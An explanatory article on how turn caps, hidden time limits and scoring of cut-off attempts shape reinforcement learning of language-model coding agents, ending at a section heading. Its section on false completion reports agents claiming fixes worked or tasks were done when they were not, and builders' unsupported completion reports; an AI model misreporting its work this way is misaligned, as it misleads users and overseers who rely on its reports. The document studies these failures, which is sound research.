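# Turn caps, step costs and time limits in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

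## How an agent's attempt ends and how it is rewarded

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading the results, often over dozens of rounds. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The agent can end an attempt by announcing that it has finished. Because attempts use computing time, developers also cap their length in rounds, text or minutes, and some subtract points from long attempts. Developers have to ask whether these limits and penalties train agents to give up early or declare a task complete too soon.

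In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) train and test a model of 72 billion parameters on software engineering tasks. One sample task is a bug in DeepChem, an open-source Python library. After a user drops one row from a ten-row dataset with the function set_shard, the library still returns a dataset size of ten. The agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one command, and the environment runs the command and returns the output. The model sees the whole history when it writes its next command.

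A successful episode (one complete run on one task) could go as follows. On turn 1 the agent lists the files, and on turn 2 it searches for set_shard and opens the file that defines it. On turn 3 it writes a short script to reproduce the error. It runs the script on turn 4 and sees ten rows where there should be nine. On turn 5 it adds one line to set_shard, as the library's developers did in their own fix. On turn 6 it runs the script again and gets nine rows, and on turn 7 it runs the existing tests. On turn 8 it issues the submit command, which is the finish action here. The command takes no arguments and ends the episode. A program then runs a separate test on the changed code and gives a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails.

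In the same episode, the agent could instead find that a package is missing, spend thirty turns trying to install it, and reach turn 40 without having submitted anything. Golubev and colleagues set the cap at 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. When the agent reaches the cap, the harness (the software that runs the agent's tools and enforces its limits) stops the episode.

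### The ways an episode can end

Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes the agent loop as a cycle with an exit check after every step. The loop may end when the model declares its solution complete, when a set of tests passes, or when the agent reaches a maximum number of steps. Training software has to handle more cases. rLLM, an open-source framework for training agents, has separate codes for an environment that reports the task as done, too many turns, an overlong prompt, an overlong response, a timeout, an error and an unknown cause. For a coding agent, these amount to five endings: the agent submits, it runs out of turns, it fills the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), it reaches the time limit, or something crashes.

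Reinforcement learning divides these endings into terminations and truncations. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a library of training environments, uses termination for an ending that belongs to the task, such as success or failure, and truncation for one imposed by an outside condition. Submission is a termination. The turn cap, the full context window and the timeout are normally truncations because they are not part of the task; the DeepChem bug, for example, is no harder to fix on turn 41 than on turn 40. When a time limit is part of the task, Gymnasium counts reaching it as termination and says the agent's inputs must include the remaining time. Language-model agents usually reach their limits without this information.

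The distinction between termination and truncation matters for algorithms that learn from their own estimates of future reward. After a termination, the agent can earn nothing more, so the algorithm counts only the reward already received. After a truncation, the algorithm should add an estimate of what the agent could have earned if the episode had continued. Older versions of the library returned a single "done" signal for both, and code that relied on it treated every time limit as if the task were over.

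Depending on the software, a timeout can count as a failure, trigger a retry or cause the episode to be left out of the training loss. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an account of a coding agent with 32 billion parameters, describes a training run that masks any episode that reaches the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout. Masking excludes the episode from the loss, so the algorithm neither reinforces nor discourages it. By default, rLLM's *workflow engine* retries after a timeout, an error or an over-long text, but keeps an episode that has run out of turns. In the training loop of PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the agent works until it submits, reaches the turn cap or times out, and the software then tests the patch in a fresh container. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reports results on a coding benchmark also named DeepSWE, counts timeouts and context-window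 failures as failures and excludes infrastructure errors.

### Outcome reward and the group-relative advantage

Most of these systems use an outcome reward, which is a single score for the finished episode and none for individual steps. Together AI awards 1 if the patch passes a selection of the project's tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Golubev and colleagues start from the same 0 or 1 but subtract a penalty for long episodes.

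A score of 0 means little by itself, because the task may be one that the model almost never solves. The usual remedy is to run the model several times on the same task and compare the attempts with one another. Golubev and colleagues run ten attempts per task, and Together AI eight. For attempt i with reward r_i, the group-relative advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the algorithm takes the mean and the standard deviation over the whole group. A positive advantage makes the attempt's choices more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose that four attempts at the DeepChem bug end as in the table, and that an attempt which reaches the cap scores 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

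| Attempt | Ending | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submits a correct patch on turn 8 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Submits a wrong patch on turn 5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Submits unchanged code on turn 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Reaches the cap on turn 40 | 0 | −0.58 |

Together AI leave out the division by the standard deviation, on the ground that it distorts the weight of easy and hard tasks. The four numbers are then 0.75 and three times −0.25. (They also compare each attempt with the mean of the others only, which here multiplies every number by 4/3.)

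The three failures receive the same advantage, whether the agent quit on turn 3 or worked for forty turns. The algorithm also applies one advantage to all the text that the model wrote in an attempt and to none of the text that the tools returned, as rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents* describes for agents that keep their full history. In attempt 4, the sensible search on turn 2 gets the same advantage, −0.58, as the fruitless installation on turn 30. An attempt's length can still affect the update, depending on the averaging method. The original group-relative method gives each attempt equal weight, whereas the variant that Golubev and colleagues use averages over all tokens in the batch, so a forty-turn failure has more influence than a three-turn failure.

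If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. The advantages are also 0 if all four succeed. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists these vanishing advantages among the weaknesses of group-relative training, and Golubev and colleagues drop such groups from the batch. A pure outcome reward therefore has no influence on how soon the model quits a task it never solves. On such a task, any small difference in score between short and long failures would be the only part of the reward that affects when the model quits.

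Wolfe quotes the developers of the model GLM-5.2, who moved away from group comparisons after finding that compaction (replacing earlier conversation with a summary) splits long runs into unequal numbers of pieces, which makes attempts hard to compare. They returned to an older method, PPO, in which a second estimator called a critic predicts future reward. The choice of method affects how precisely training can assign credit to a particular turn, but not what training rewards.

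### Stopping against continuing

Return to the agent at the end of turn 5, when it has edited set_shard and has not yet run the result. It can submit, or it can take another turn. Let Q(stop) be the expected reward if it submits now, and Q(continue) the expected reward if it takes another turn and then goes on as it currently tends to. Under a 0-or-1 reward, Q(stop) is the probability that the present patch passes the test. If p is the probability that the model submits at this point, the expected reward from here is

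p × Q(stop) + (1 − p) × Q(continue).

Policy-gradient training, the family to which all these methods belong, changes p in the direction that raises this quantity. For a choice between two actions, the slope with respect to the model's internal score for submitting (its log-odds) is

p × (1 − p) × [Q(stop) − Q(continue)].

The first two factors are never negative, so the sign of the bracketed term determines the direction of the update. Training pushes the agent to stop when the expected reward for stopping now exceeds the expected reward for continuing, and to continue otherwise. The model need not compare the two options, or even represent them as a choice, because the update directly changes how likely it is to stop. Liang and colleagues train a model to estimate expected reward, both for the state before an action and for the state together with the action. A group-relative method never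 computes these estimates. The difference between stopping and continuing affects its updates only on average, over many groups in which some attempts submitted at such a point and others went on to test. In any single group, chance may outweigh that difference.

Invented numbers for the DeepChem case show how a turn cap can change what training favours. Suppose the untested patch has a 60% chance of passing, and an agent that runs its script and repairs what it finds ends up with a correct patch 85% of the time. The bracket is then 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25, and training favours testing. Now suppose the bug and the model are the same, but the cap is so close that 40% of the agents that continue run out of turns before they submit, and score 0. Continuing is then worth 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, which is less than 0.60, so training favours submitting the untested patch.

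A pure outcome reward with no limit gives a competent agent hardly any reason to stop early. The agent could always take one more turn, change nothing, and submit on the turn after, so continuing would be worth at least as much as stopping. Real agents are less careful, and Together AI describe attempts that reach a correct patch within the first ten steps and then alter unrelated files. An agent with that habit does better by stopping early. Training can in principle respond by improving the later turns instead of cutting them, but a single score for the whole run does little to show which turns made the result worse.

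The cap also determines how much reward an agent can reach, and an agent trained under a very tight cap has rarely been rewarded for persisting. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on repository tasks with three different caps on tool calls per episode. After training, success was still 3% with a cap of 10 calls, but rose to 18% with 25 and 22% with 40. The untrained model scored 3 or 4% under all three caps. They also raised the token limit from about 3,000 to about 6,000 as they raised the cap, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra turns alone. In a text adventure whose shortest solution takes four steps, a smaller model reached 55% success after training with a cap of six steps and 88% with a cap of sixteen.

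### False completion, giving up and justified stops

The comparison above concerns the trainer's reward, but from the user's side a stop is premature if the task is unfinished and further work within the limit would have been worthwhile. When the agent also says or implies that the task is done, the premature stop is a false completion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real session. A developer reported missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The developer restarted the server and met the same errors, because the new routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run. Running the server once would have exposed the fault. In a case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer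 asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked from end to end, and the agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. The developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

Giving up means ending the episode without claiming success while the task might still be solved. An agent on the DeepChem bug would be giving up if a missing package stopped its script on turn 4 and it ended the episode with a note that it could not run the code, although its instructions allow it to install packages. Such a note can be honest. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, checks the builders' final reports against the record of what they did. In all nine unsupported reports, the builders claimed completion. In 21 reports, they admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicts none of these. The check does not show whether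 those 21 builders could have got further with the turns they had left.

Golubev and colleagues give a clear example of a justified stop in a demonstration they wrote for their untrained model. A script should print the first ten prime numbers, but its output includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. The agent creates a file, pastes in the script, runs it, corrects the upper bound of a loop, runs it again and sees the right ten numbers. It then goes through a checklist and submits on the sixth turn. Stopping before the task is finished can also be justified, if the agent says that it is unfinished and the remaining chance of success is too small to make continuing worthwhile.

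Whether an agent gave up too early or was right to stop depends on what more work would have achieved, and a transcript seldom shows that. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of agent failures, defines premature termination as stopping before the output meets the required conditions. This definition is easy to check, but it also applies to an agent that rightly abandons a hopeless task. The study also names the opposite error, termination miss, in which an agent keeps acting after producing its final answer.

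Some agents make the opposite error and keep acting after the task is done. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models that act in simulated houses. They scored separately whether a model reached the required state and whether it also ended the episode with a correct report. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct report was also required, Doubao-Seed-1.8 succeeded in 37.1% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in only 17.4%, in large part because InternVL3.5-38B often kept acting until its steps ran out. These models had no signal that an action had worked, which makes stopping harder for them than for a coding agent with a test suite. Still, the result shows that knowing when to stop is partly separate from being able to do the work, and that a model can stop too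 late as well as too early.

An agent that stops too soon may have learned to do so from its rewards, or it may have misjudged its own work. The training set-up can teach an agent to stop too soon through limits it cannot see, the score for an attempt that reaches them, the penalty for each further turn, and any reward for the finish action. Which of these favour stopping over continuing, and by how much?

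## Time limits the agent cannot see

Suppose the agent working on the DeepChem bug has a cap of 40 turns that its prompt does not mention. If it has an untested patch after turn 5, it should run its script, because it has 35 turns left for repairs. If it has the same patch after turn 39, it should submit at once, because the next turn is its last. The code and the bug report are identical in the two situations, so an agent whose input shows the code but not the time has to behave the same way in both.

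Researchers studied this problem in puzzles and simulated robots well before they trained language models as agents. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) analyses two kinds of limit. Some belong to the task, as when a robot has 300 steps to travel as far as it can. Others exist only for convenience in training, for example to restart a simulation often so that the agent meets more varied situations. A turn cap on a language-model agent usually starts as a convenience, but a developer who scores every cut-off attempt 0 has in effect made it part of the task.

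*Reinforcement Learning with Time* (Harada, 1997) examined tasks with a fixed number of steps. A general-purpose algorithm can solve them if the designer adds the time to each state. Harada argued that this is inefficient because the algorithm does not use what the designer knows about the structure of the environment. He proposed keeping time as part of the environment model instead. Pardo and colleagues credit Harada with being the first in reinforcement learning to show that time-limited tasks need a notion of time, and add that later researchers largely overlooked this result.

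### Why a hidden limit makes states look alike

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. With a limit of T steps, the remaining time affects what happens next, so the state must include it. Pardo and colleagues picture such a task as a stack of T copies of the environment. Each action moves the agent to the next copy, and the episode ends after the last one.

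If an agent's input omits the remaining time and that time matters, its task is partially observable. States that differ only in their remaining time look identical to the agent, a problem known as state aliasing.

To an agent that cannot see the time limit, cut-offs seem to happen at random, with a probability that depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent spends a whole episode of T steps in its starting state, one of those T steps ends the episode, so the risk of a cut-off there appears to be 1/T. If it always leaves that state immediately, the risk there appears to be zero. These apparent risks change whenever training changes the agent's behaviour.

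The confusion is worst for algorithms that bootstrap, meaning that they update one estimate of future reward partly from another. Let v(s, k) be the expected future reward from state s with k steps left. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, a time-aware algorithm moves its estimate towards the target

y = r, if the episode ends there,
y = r + γ v(s′, k − 1), otherwise.

Without k, the algorithm has only one estimate for each state. It moves that estimate towards the reward r when the time limit falls on this step, and towards r + γ v(s′) otherwise. Here v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for every step of delay. The estimate settles on an average that is wrong in both cases.

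### Three small problems

Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A. On each step there, it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and each step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps, so the best plan is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, for a total reward of 1.

An agent without a clock has the same input on every step in A, so it must jump with the same probability p each time. With T = 2, a jump on the first step earns 1 point and then loses it, while a jump on the second step earns 1. The expected total is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, at p = 1/2. With T = 3, a jump on the first, second or third step gives a total of −1, 0 or 1. The expected total is −p + p(1 − p)², which is negative for every p above 0, so the best policy is never to jump. The same is true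 of any longer limit. More training would not help, because the agent still could not tell which step it is on.

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, not seeing the remaining time hurts the agent during training. The agent moves on a grid with a goal worth 50 points in the top-right corner and another worth 20 in the bottom-left. It loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying in place. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends after three steps or when it reaches a goal. The best policy is to go to the closest goal if it is within three steps and otherwise to stay put. An agent can follow this policy without knowing how much time is left, since it either walks straight to a goal or never moves.

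Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on this grid with Q-learning, a bootstrapping method that keeps a table of estimated future reward. For a cell next to the 50-point goal, the estimate converges to 49, the reward minus the cost of one move. From a cell farther away, the agent may have one, two or three steps left, and the analysis gives each case a weight of one third. If the move is the last one, the target is −1. In the other two thirds of cases, the target also includes the discounted estimate for the next cell:

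v(s) = 2/3 × (−1 + γ max v(s′)) + 1/3 × (−1)

The maximum is over the neighbouring cells, and γ is 0.99. The middle column shows the formula's values for cells at increasing distances from the 50-point goal, ignoring the other goal.

| Moves to the goal | Value learned without a clock | True value with three steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 |
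| 5 | 6.9 | 0 |

The cell four moves from the goal has a learned value of 12, even though the agent has only three steps. Value has spread from the goal, cell by cell, to cells from which the agent cannot reach the goal in time. The trained agent sets off from these cells anyway and is penalized for three moves without receiving the goal's reward. The time-aware agent, which has a separate table for each time step, stays where it is.

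The third problem, Queue of Cars, requires the agent to change its behaviour as time runs out. A car is stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from an exit, and earns 1 point if it gets there before the time limit. On each step it can stay in the queue, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash.

Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%, so the agent should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if the queue has not moved, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once, and again if the first attempt neither succeeds nor ends in a crash, gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The right action in the same slot therefore depends on how many steps are left. Pardo and colleagues'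 time-aware agent learned to choose well for each slot and remaining time. Agents that could not see the remaining time learned various worse mixtures of waiting and overtaking, depending on the random seed of the training run.

### A photo finish and a robot that stood still

Pardo and colleagues then trained agents on nine control tasks from OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. Most of the tasks involved simulated robots, and all but one had a limit of 1,000 steps. Some agents received the remaining time as part of their input and others did not. All were trained with PPO, the critic-based method that the GLM-5.2 developers returned to.

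With a discount factor of 0.99, the versions with and without a clock often improved at the same rate at first, and then the one without a clock levelled off. Pardo and colleagues explain that a robot that no longer falls over reaches the time limit more often, so the conflicting targets become more common as the agent improves. With no discounting (γ = 1), training without a clock often collapsed.

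Discounting softens the problem. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright in a 1,000-step episode. Without discounting, the reward still to come falls from 1,000 at the start to 10 when ten steps remain, even if the robot's posture is the same. With γ = 0.99, it is about 100 at the start, 99.3 halfway through, and 9.6 when ten steps remain, so a single estimate of about 100 is nearly right for the first half of the episode and badly wrong only towards the end.

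The clearest difference in behaviour appeared in Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. Under a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, gaining some extra distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". An agent that could not see the remaining time and was trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect the reward for staying upright.

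A large bonus for staying upright can also make an agent stand still. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied the bonus that a two-legged robot received for not falling. Without the bonus, the robot rarely learned to walk, and with five times the usual bonus, it balanced and never took a step. In Pardo and colleagues' experiment, however, the time-aware agent received the same bonus as the agent that couldn't see the time, and it still hopped forward, so being unable to see the remaining time made a difference there.

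### Limits that exist only for training

A photo finish is a good solution if the episode really ends at step 300. If the simulation continued, the robot would fall. A developer who wants a robot that keeps hopping indefinitely still has reason to keep training episodes short, because frequent restarts expose the agent to more varied situations. In that case Pardo and colleagues leave the clock out and change the update. Their method, partial-episode bootstrapping, rests on the fact that the value of a state is the reward collected before the cut-off plus the discounted value of the state in which the cut-off occurred:

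v(s) = E[ R + γ^(T−t) v(S_T) ]

where R is the discounted reward collected from step t up to the limit T, and S_T is the state at the limit. The update target becomes

y = r, if the task itself ends there,
y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including at a timeout.

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, this change teaches the agent to go for the more rewarding goal from any cell, which is the best policy for an agent with unlimited time. The four-move walk that was a mistake under a real three-step limit is now correct. Whether the trained agent persists too long depends on whether the developer intends the limit as a real deadline.

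On Hopper, agents trained with partial-episode bootstrapping learned from short episodes to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. (The paper gives the training limit as 200 steps in one place and 300 in another.) They clearly outperformed ordinary PPO agents, including those trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. Another test used a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping again did far better.

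The method also helps algorithms that learn from stored experience. Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning on one gridworld became much worse as they enlarged the store. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result and then changed only the treatment of timeouts. Learning became much faster, and the size of the store had almost no effect. Pardo and colleagues had argued that timeouts occur in different places as the agent's behaviour changes, so old records of where episodes ended become misleading.

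Reda and colleagues tested the method with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator, averaging ten runs per experiment. They found significant improvements, especially for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which reach the time limit more readily than the others. Two independent studies have now found the benefit, but both used simulated robots that receive reward on every step, unlike a coding agent that receives a single reward at submission.

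Code that relied on the library's old "done" signal lacked this correction. As the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, explains in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, many programs computed the target as

reward + γ × (1 − done) × v(next state),

where "done" was 1 after any ending. In July 2022 the foundation checked the first four tutorials that Google returned for a popular algorithm, and only one of them handled timeouts correctly. The correct formula replaces "done" with "terminated", which is 1 only if the task itself has ended. The developers considered a new type of "done" signal that would carry the extra information and still work with old code. They rejected it because old programs would have gone on running without an error, and nobody would have had a reason to correct them. Since version 0.26 the library has instead returned two separate values, "terminated"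 and "truncated". It also offers an optional component, TimeAwareObservation, that adds the current time step to the agent's input.

### What carries over to language models

In the classical experiments, a hidden limit makes agents mistime their actions, but not always by stopping early. The direction of the error depends on the task and the algorithm. The Hopper agent wrongly stood still, the gridworld agent kept walking when it should have stayed put, and in the Last Moment problem, an agent without a clock lets the final step pass without jumping. A coding agent might equally submit an untested patch with plenty of turns left or still be installing packages when the harness stops it.

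Value leakage affects only methods that bootstrap. Pardo and colleagues note that it does not affect methods based on complete returns, meaning the total reward an episode earned. If an agent always starts four moves from the goal and has three steps, no episode reaches the goal, so there is no reward to leak. Group-relative training also uses complete returns, because it relies on the score of the finished attempt. A method with a critic, such as PPO, is susceptible to the extent that it replaces later rewards with the critic's estimates and the critic cannot infer the remaining time.

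However, training on complete returns does not let the agent see the time. In the Last Moment problem, the best fixed probability of jumping is 1/2 at T = 2 and 0 at any longer limit, whatever the training method. A language model trained on complete scores would also have to use the same action probabilities at different times if its input looked the same at those times.

An agent's input usually differs from turn to turn. If it receives its full history, its input contains 4 earlier commands on turn 5 and 38 on turn 39. Pardo and colleagues remark that an agent needs only the elapsed time if the limit never varies, and that it could measure this itself. So an agent with a fixed cap and a full history can in principle distinguish states with different remaining time, even if the prompt never mentions the cap. The model could learn the cap from its scores. If attempts that reach turn 40 without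 a submission always score 0, training will favour submitting when the transcript is nearly that long. A rough sense of the transcript's length would be enough. This is an inference from the theory, and how precisely trained agents learn such a cap is an empirical question.

The cap's effect on behaviour would depend on how often attempts come near it. Pardo and colleagues suggest that agents that cannot see the time remaining often do reasonably well because the limits are so long that timeouts rarely occur. A cap of 40 turns has little effect on what the model learns if nearly all attempts at a task end by turn 15, but it affects a large share of the updates if half of them reach turn 40.

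A model that has learned a cap in this way can keep acting on it after the cap changes. Suppose a model has learned to submit whatever it has by turn 38, and a user then runs it with 200 turns available. On a hard task it would still tend to submit prematurely, around turn 38, much as the Hopper agent would throw itself forward at step 300 of a longer run. With only 20 turns, the same model could reach the limit without submitting a good patch it had already written.

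The context window resembles a fixed turn cap because its size is constant for a given set-up and the transcript that fills it is in the model's input. Compaction weakens the cues for both limits. After the harness replaces thirty turns with a one-page summary, the visible history is short, and the model cannot tell how many turns have passed unless the summary records the number.

#### Caps that vary

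If the developer changes the cap from one attempt to the next without telling the model, counting turns is no longer enough. The model can learn how often attempts end at each length, but it cannot infer the cap of the attempt it is working on. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, studied this case mathematically. They consider an episode length H drawn at random and hidden from the learner during the episode. Maximising the expected total reward is then equivalent to maximising a discounted total over an unlimited episode, in which a reward on step h has the weight

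γ(h) = P(H ≥ h),

the probability that the episode is still running on that step. To see this, note that the learner collects the reward on step h only in episodes at least h steps long. If every step carries the same chance of a cut-off, the result is ordinary discounting with a constant factor. Other distributions give other patterns. Mandal and colleagues also show that a learner can estimate an unknown distribution of lengths from experience.

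A coding agent receives its reward on the turn when it submits. Suppose the cap is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80 turns, and an attempt that is cut off scores 0. A correct patch always earns its reward if the agent submits it on turn 15, but only three times in four on turn 30 and half the time on turn 50. A varied hidden cap therefore favours early submission even though the developer has set no penalty for length.

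A hidden cap can lead an agent to submit too late or too early. Suppose an agent is about to use turn 20 and has an untested patch. If it tests and repairs the patch and submits on turn 22, the patch will be correct 85% of the time, but only three quarters of attempts last that long. Testing therefore succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64. If the untested patch has a 60% chance of passing, training favours testing, and a quarter of the attempts end with nothing submitted. If the patch has a 70% chance, training favours immediate submission, even though three quarters of the attempts had at least 20 turns left. An agent that knew its cap could submit when the cap was 20 and test otherwise. With the 70% patch, its success rate would be 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.81, instead of 0.70.

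#### Clock time and changed limits

A timeout in minutes is harder to infer than a cap in turns, because most of the time may pass while the model is waiting. Together AI's training run stopped attempts after 20 minutes. If an installation command takes 15 of those minutes and returns one line of output, the transcript looks almost the same as if it had taken two seconds.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested whether language models can relate text to time. They showed six models pairs of conversations, told them that one model had written both replies at constant speed, and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases without further hints, and in 93% to 100% when given the token counts. A model can therefore use the length of its own output as a rough clock if its speed is steady. But Wang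 and colleagues point out that it cannot infer how long a user took to write a message, because the same number of tokens may take seconds or hours to arrive. The same should be true of tool output, although they did not test this.

Printing the time beside each tool result would give the agent some of the missing information, but models do not always use it well. In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues added timestamps that contradicted the lengths of the replies. The two strongest reasoning models followed the timestamps in at least 98% of cases, while one small model did so in only 27%. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) covers 18 models in conversations with tool calls and concludes that agents often fail to account for the time that passes between messages. Neither experiment involved a deadline for the agent's own work.

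An agent cannot tell from its transcript that someone has changed the limit at deployment. If a model trained under a 40-turn cap runs in a harness with a 15-turn cap, the first 14 turns may look the same as they did in training. Training under varied limits does not solve this unless the input also includes the current limit. *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) proposes methods that let an agent adapt to different time restrictions without retraining. Tom A. Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents*, report that language-model agents trained with stated budgets also adapt to budgets not used in training.

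## How an attempt cut off by the limit is scored

A hidden limit affects training through the score given to interrupted attempts. Suppose the harness stops the DeepChem agent on turn 40, after it has edited set_shard but before it has submitted. The developer can score the attempt 0, run the tests on the patch anyway, mask the attempt, or estimate how it would have ended. Each of these rules has been used in published training runs, and they differ in how strongly they favour submitting without a last check.

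### One more check

Suppose the agent's current patch passes with probability q = 0.6. The agent can submit it now, or first spend one turn on a check that raises the probability to q + Δ. During that extra turn, a limit the agent cannot see ends the attempt with probability h = 0.05, leaving the patch unchanged.

If an interrupted attempt scores 0, submitting now is worth q and checking is worth (1 − h)(q + Δ). Checking is better only if

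Δ > qh / (1 − h) = 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.032.

Training therefore discourages a check that would raise the patch's chance of passing by two percentage points, although a user with no such limit would want the check.

If the harness grades the patch as it stands, an attempt interrupted during the check still scores q on average. The expected score from checking is then hq + (1 − h)(q + Δ) = q + (1 − h)Δ, which exceeds q whenever Δ is positive. Masking interrupted attempts also favors checking whenever Δ is positive, provided that the group's mean also excludes them, because the update then compares q with q + Δ. Some developers choose a rule between the first two and give an interrupted attempt half the score its patch would have received.

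| Treatment of an interrupted attempt | Expected reward for checking | Smallest Δ that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.95 × (0.6 + Δ) | 0.032 |
| Half the grade of the patch | 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × (0.6 + Δ) | 0.016 |
| Full grade of the patch | 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × (0.6 + Δ) | any positive Δ |
| Mask | 0.6 + Δ, among attempts that count | any positive Δ |

When an attempt cut off by the limit scores 0, the threshold is proportional to q. An agent with a promising patch risks losing the score it could get by submitting, while an agent with no working patch scores 0 whether it quits or reaches the limit. So in this model, the zero score encourages agents to submit hastily but doesn't affect whether they give up.

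The risk also compounds over longer checks. The chance of surviving ten more turns is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. Since this is below 0.6, a ten-turn investigation would not be worthwhile even if it made the patch certain to pass.

A fixed cap that the agent knows removes the pressure for most of the attempt. With a cap of 40 turns, h is 0 on turn 5, so any useful check is worth making under all four rules. The agent can safely start a three-turn check and repair as late as turn 37, because it can still submit on turn 40. This assumes that the harness accepts a submission on the last turn, as in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), which allows coding agents 60 turns in training and 150 in evaluation. If the agent starts the same check after turn 37, it loses its whole reward under a rule that scores cut-off attempts as zero. With a timeout in minutes, some risk remains throughout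 the attempt, because the agent cannot tell in advance how long a command will take.

### Scoring the attempt zero

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for training coding agents, states the zero rule clearly. An attempt can earn the reward of 1 only if the agent explicitly submits its work. An attempt that uses up its 100 turns, 131,072 tokens or allotted time without submitting scores 0. A malformed tool call, or a single response that breaks off in the middle, scores −1.

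Liu and colleagues reason that a malformed call is no evidence of whether the model can fix the bug, whereas an agent that runs out of turns has made a real attempt. A penalty below 0 for running out would discourage exploration. Their rule treats a wrong submission and an attempt that runs out of turns the same. It also gives 0 to an agent that has a correct patch when the turns run out, and the threshold of 0.032 comes from those cases.

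Trained under this rule, their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. In an earlier stress test on 160 tasks, a training recipe without the explicit requirements collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. A version with them reached 74.5% and began to collapse only at the forty-second pass. That version also ended attempts for malformed output and repeated tool calls, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how it treated the turn cap.

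A zero score worked less well for Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *SWE-Master*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of successful attempts, then applied reinforcement learning. Early in this second stage, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns, tokens or time. In many of these, the agent kept writing tests and changing the code without submitting. When Song and colleagues tested the abandoned patches, about 24.3% solved the issue, so roughly one attempt in twenty had scored 0 despite producing a correct patch.

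The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed, although the calculation above suggests that training should push such agents to submit sooner. Song and colleagues attribute the missing submissions mainly to underconfidence, which led the agents to run redundant checks or tests so strict that their own patches could not pass. A reward can favour submitting and still fail to change behaviour before something else in the training goes wrong.

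*CoTrace* (2026) describes an extreme case with terminal agents, which work by typing commands. The agents never submitted their work, so every attempt scored 0 and every group-relative advantage was 0. The cause was a prompt that never told the agents how to submit, though at first it looked like a lack of ability. After the developers fixed the prompt and corrected the working directory, some attempts earned reward. When unsubmitted attempts score 0, a developer who looks only at scores can't distinguish an agent that can't solve the task from one that never submits its work.

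*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on text and images, penalises attempts for reaching the cap only if they are unsuccessful, and never lets the reward of a valid attempt fall below 0. The penalty can therefore reduce any reward that a valid but unsuccessful attempt earned for something else, but one that earned nothing still scores 0.

### Grading the work as it stands

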